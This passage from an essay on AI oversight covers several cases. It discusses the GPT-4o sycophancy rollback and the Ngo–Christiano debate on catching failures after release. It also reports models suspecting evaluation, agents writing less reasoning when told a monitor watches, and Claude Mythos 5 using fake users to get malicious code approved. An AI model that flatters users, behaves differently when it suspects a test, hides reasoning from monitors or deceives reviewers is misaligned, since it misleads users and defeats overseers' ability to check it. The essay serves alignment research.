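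This episode supports premises 2 and 3 better than most laboratory results do, because nobody designed it to produce flattery. A single update is unlikely to have made the model much worse at recognising flattery, yet its behaviour changed a great deal. However, OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company didn't report whether the model could have identified its own answers as sycophantic, so the case provides little direct evidence of what the model could recognise.

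The testers noticed the problem before release, using only their experience and taste, so the quality at issue could be checked. OpenAI gave their judgement too little weight, even though they were the better evaluator, probably because an impression is harder to defend in a meeting than a favourable trial. The people who use a measure can therefore create a gap that better measurement alone wouldn't close.

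### Finding failures after release

In their 2021 discussion, Ngo and Christiano disagreed about how much this kind of discovery helps. Ngo expected people to study deployed systems far more closely than single training examples, and imagined whole academic disciplines in which thousands of people would spend years studying how the most powerful systems behave. He thought they would find the failures, and that people could then stop using the systems responsible.

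Christiano expected developers to adjust their training until systems did well in those studies too. The studies are, by definition, people's best attempt to tell whether a system does what they want, so anyone who uses the results to choose between methods can select only for what the studies can detect. Developers could also train a model to predict the slow studies' results and use its predictions as a quick reward.

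Ngo thought this kind of selection would be weak because it is so slow. He wrote that people achieve most of what they do by design and by trial and error over days or weeks, and very little by trying something for a year and seeing how it turns out. A system that passed the long studies would therefore probably owe its success to good design.

GPT-4o's flattery supports Ngo on the first point. Within three days, public use exposed a fault that training had encouraged and OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI reversed it in about a day. User feedback had helped both to cause the problem and to expose it, which suggests that people's reactions over several days of use can contain information that their reaction to a single answer doesn't.

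OpenAI's next steps look more like Christiano's account. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and refine its training to steer models away from flattery. These sensible changes also turned a fault that people had discovered after release into one that developers select against before release. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, a faster cycle than Ngo had assumed.

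How much a test's gaps matter depends on what developers do with the models that fail it. Suppose that 20 out of 100 candidate models flatter people openly, 20 do it subtly, and 60 don't do it, and that a test catches only the open kind. If developers discard the models that fail, 20 of the remaining 80 are subtle flatterers. Their share rises from 20 to 25 per cent, which is a modest drawback compared with the benefit of removing the open flatterers. If developers instead retrain the 20 failures until they pass, and half of them stop flattering while the other half learn to do it subtly, there are 30 subtle flatterers among the 100 models, up from 20.

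Nobody can tell from the GPT-4o case which of these is closer to what happened. To find out, researchers would have to test successive models with a measure of sycophancy that no company uses in training or release decisions. They might check whether people who discussed a decision with each model for a month became better able to state the case against that decision.

The GPT-4o rollback is also a biased sample, because flattery crude enough to draw user complaints within days was always likely to be noticed. A model that left each user slightly more attached to their existing opinions might take years to detect, and would look good in trials throughout. The rollback is therefore good evidence that people find conspicuous failures quickly, but Christiano was mostly worried about failures that are harder to notice.

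### Models that suspect a test

Ngo's argument also depends on systems behaving the same way when studied as they do elsewhere, which became much harder to assume in 2026. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

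A model can consider that it may be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic has tried to measure whether models act on it. It uses tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a definite choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

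People need that estimate to interpret a good result. AISI and Anthropic both judged Claude Mythos 5, the model that created fake users to get malicious code approved, the most aggressive they had tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models did better. One explanation is that the newer models were trained better, and the other is that they noticed they were being tested. Both explanations fit the same test scores, just as the SmartVault's two reporters gave the same answers in training.

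The 96 per cent figure would be more informative with a matching figure for real use. If the model also suspects a test in 90 per cent of ordinary jobs, its suspicion hardly distinguishes tests from real use, and a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would behave well nearly everywhere. If it suspects a test in only 5 per cent of ordinary jobs, its good behaviour in tests could be very weak evidence of how it behaves in the other 95 per cent. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it is being tested, but people have to be able to check whether it does.

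Developers now commonly have one AI agent monitor what another does and writes, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

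### Other reasons why the domains differ

Proofs and flattery differ in many ways besides how easily people can check them. Mathematics and programming have huge public collections of careful work, including Lean's library. AI companies also have strong commercial reasons to invest in code, and proving a famous theorem is excellent publicity. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took months of guidance from an expert at Anthropic, which few chatbot users receive. Such guidance isn't the whole explanation, since Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

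Easy checking causes some of these differences. A company that has a proof checker can generate problems and train on the solutions that pass, which gives it more data. The checker also makes spending easier to justify, because managers can see what they are getting. If researchers compared domains with equal data and investment, they would remove part of the effect they were trying to measure.

The slower progress on judged work isn't simply due to a lack of time, since developers were training chatbots on human preferences before large-scale training on verifiable rewards became common. Methods that help people judge better, such as debate, have been used far less in deployed products and may yet speed up this progress.

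A more serious problem is that the evidence compares the best results on tasks with checkable answers with some of the worst on tasks without them. Chatbots have given many people useful explanations and sound advice, most of it without a mechanical check. Much of that ability comes from pretraining and may have improved along with the models' other abilities. Training on problems with checkable answers could also make a model more careful in its advice. If it did so reliably, the argument's conclusion would matter much less in practice.

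Comparisons within one field avoid some of these difficulties. Mathematicians can check a model's informal proof by reading it, or its formal proof by running it through Lean. The subject, the model's knowledge of it, the training data and the company's funding are the same in both cases. Bowkis and colleagues cite work in which models produced informal proofs that were compelling but false, whereas Lean rejects a formal proof with a false step, so the unreliable proofs are the ones that a person has to judge by reading.
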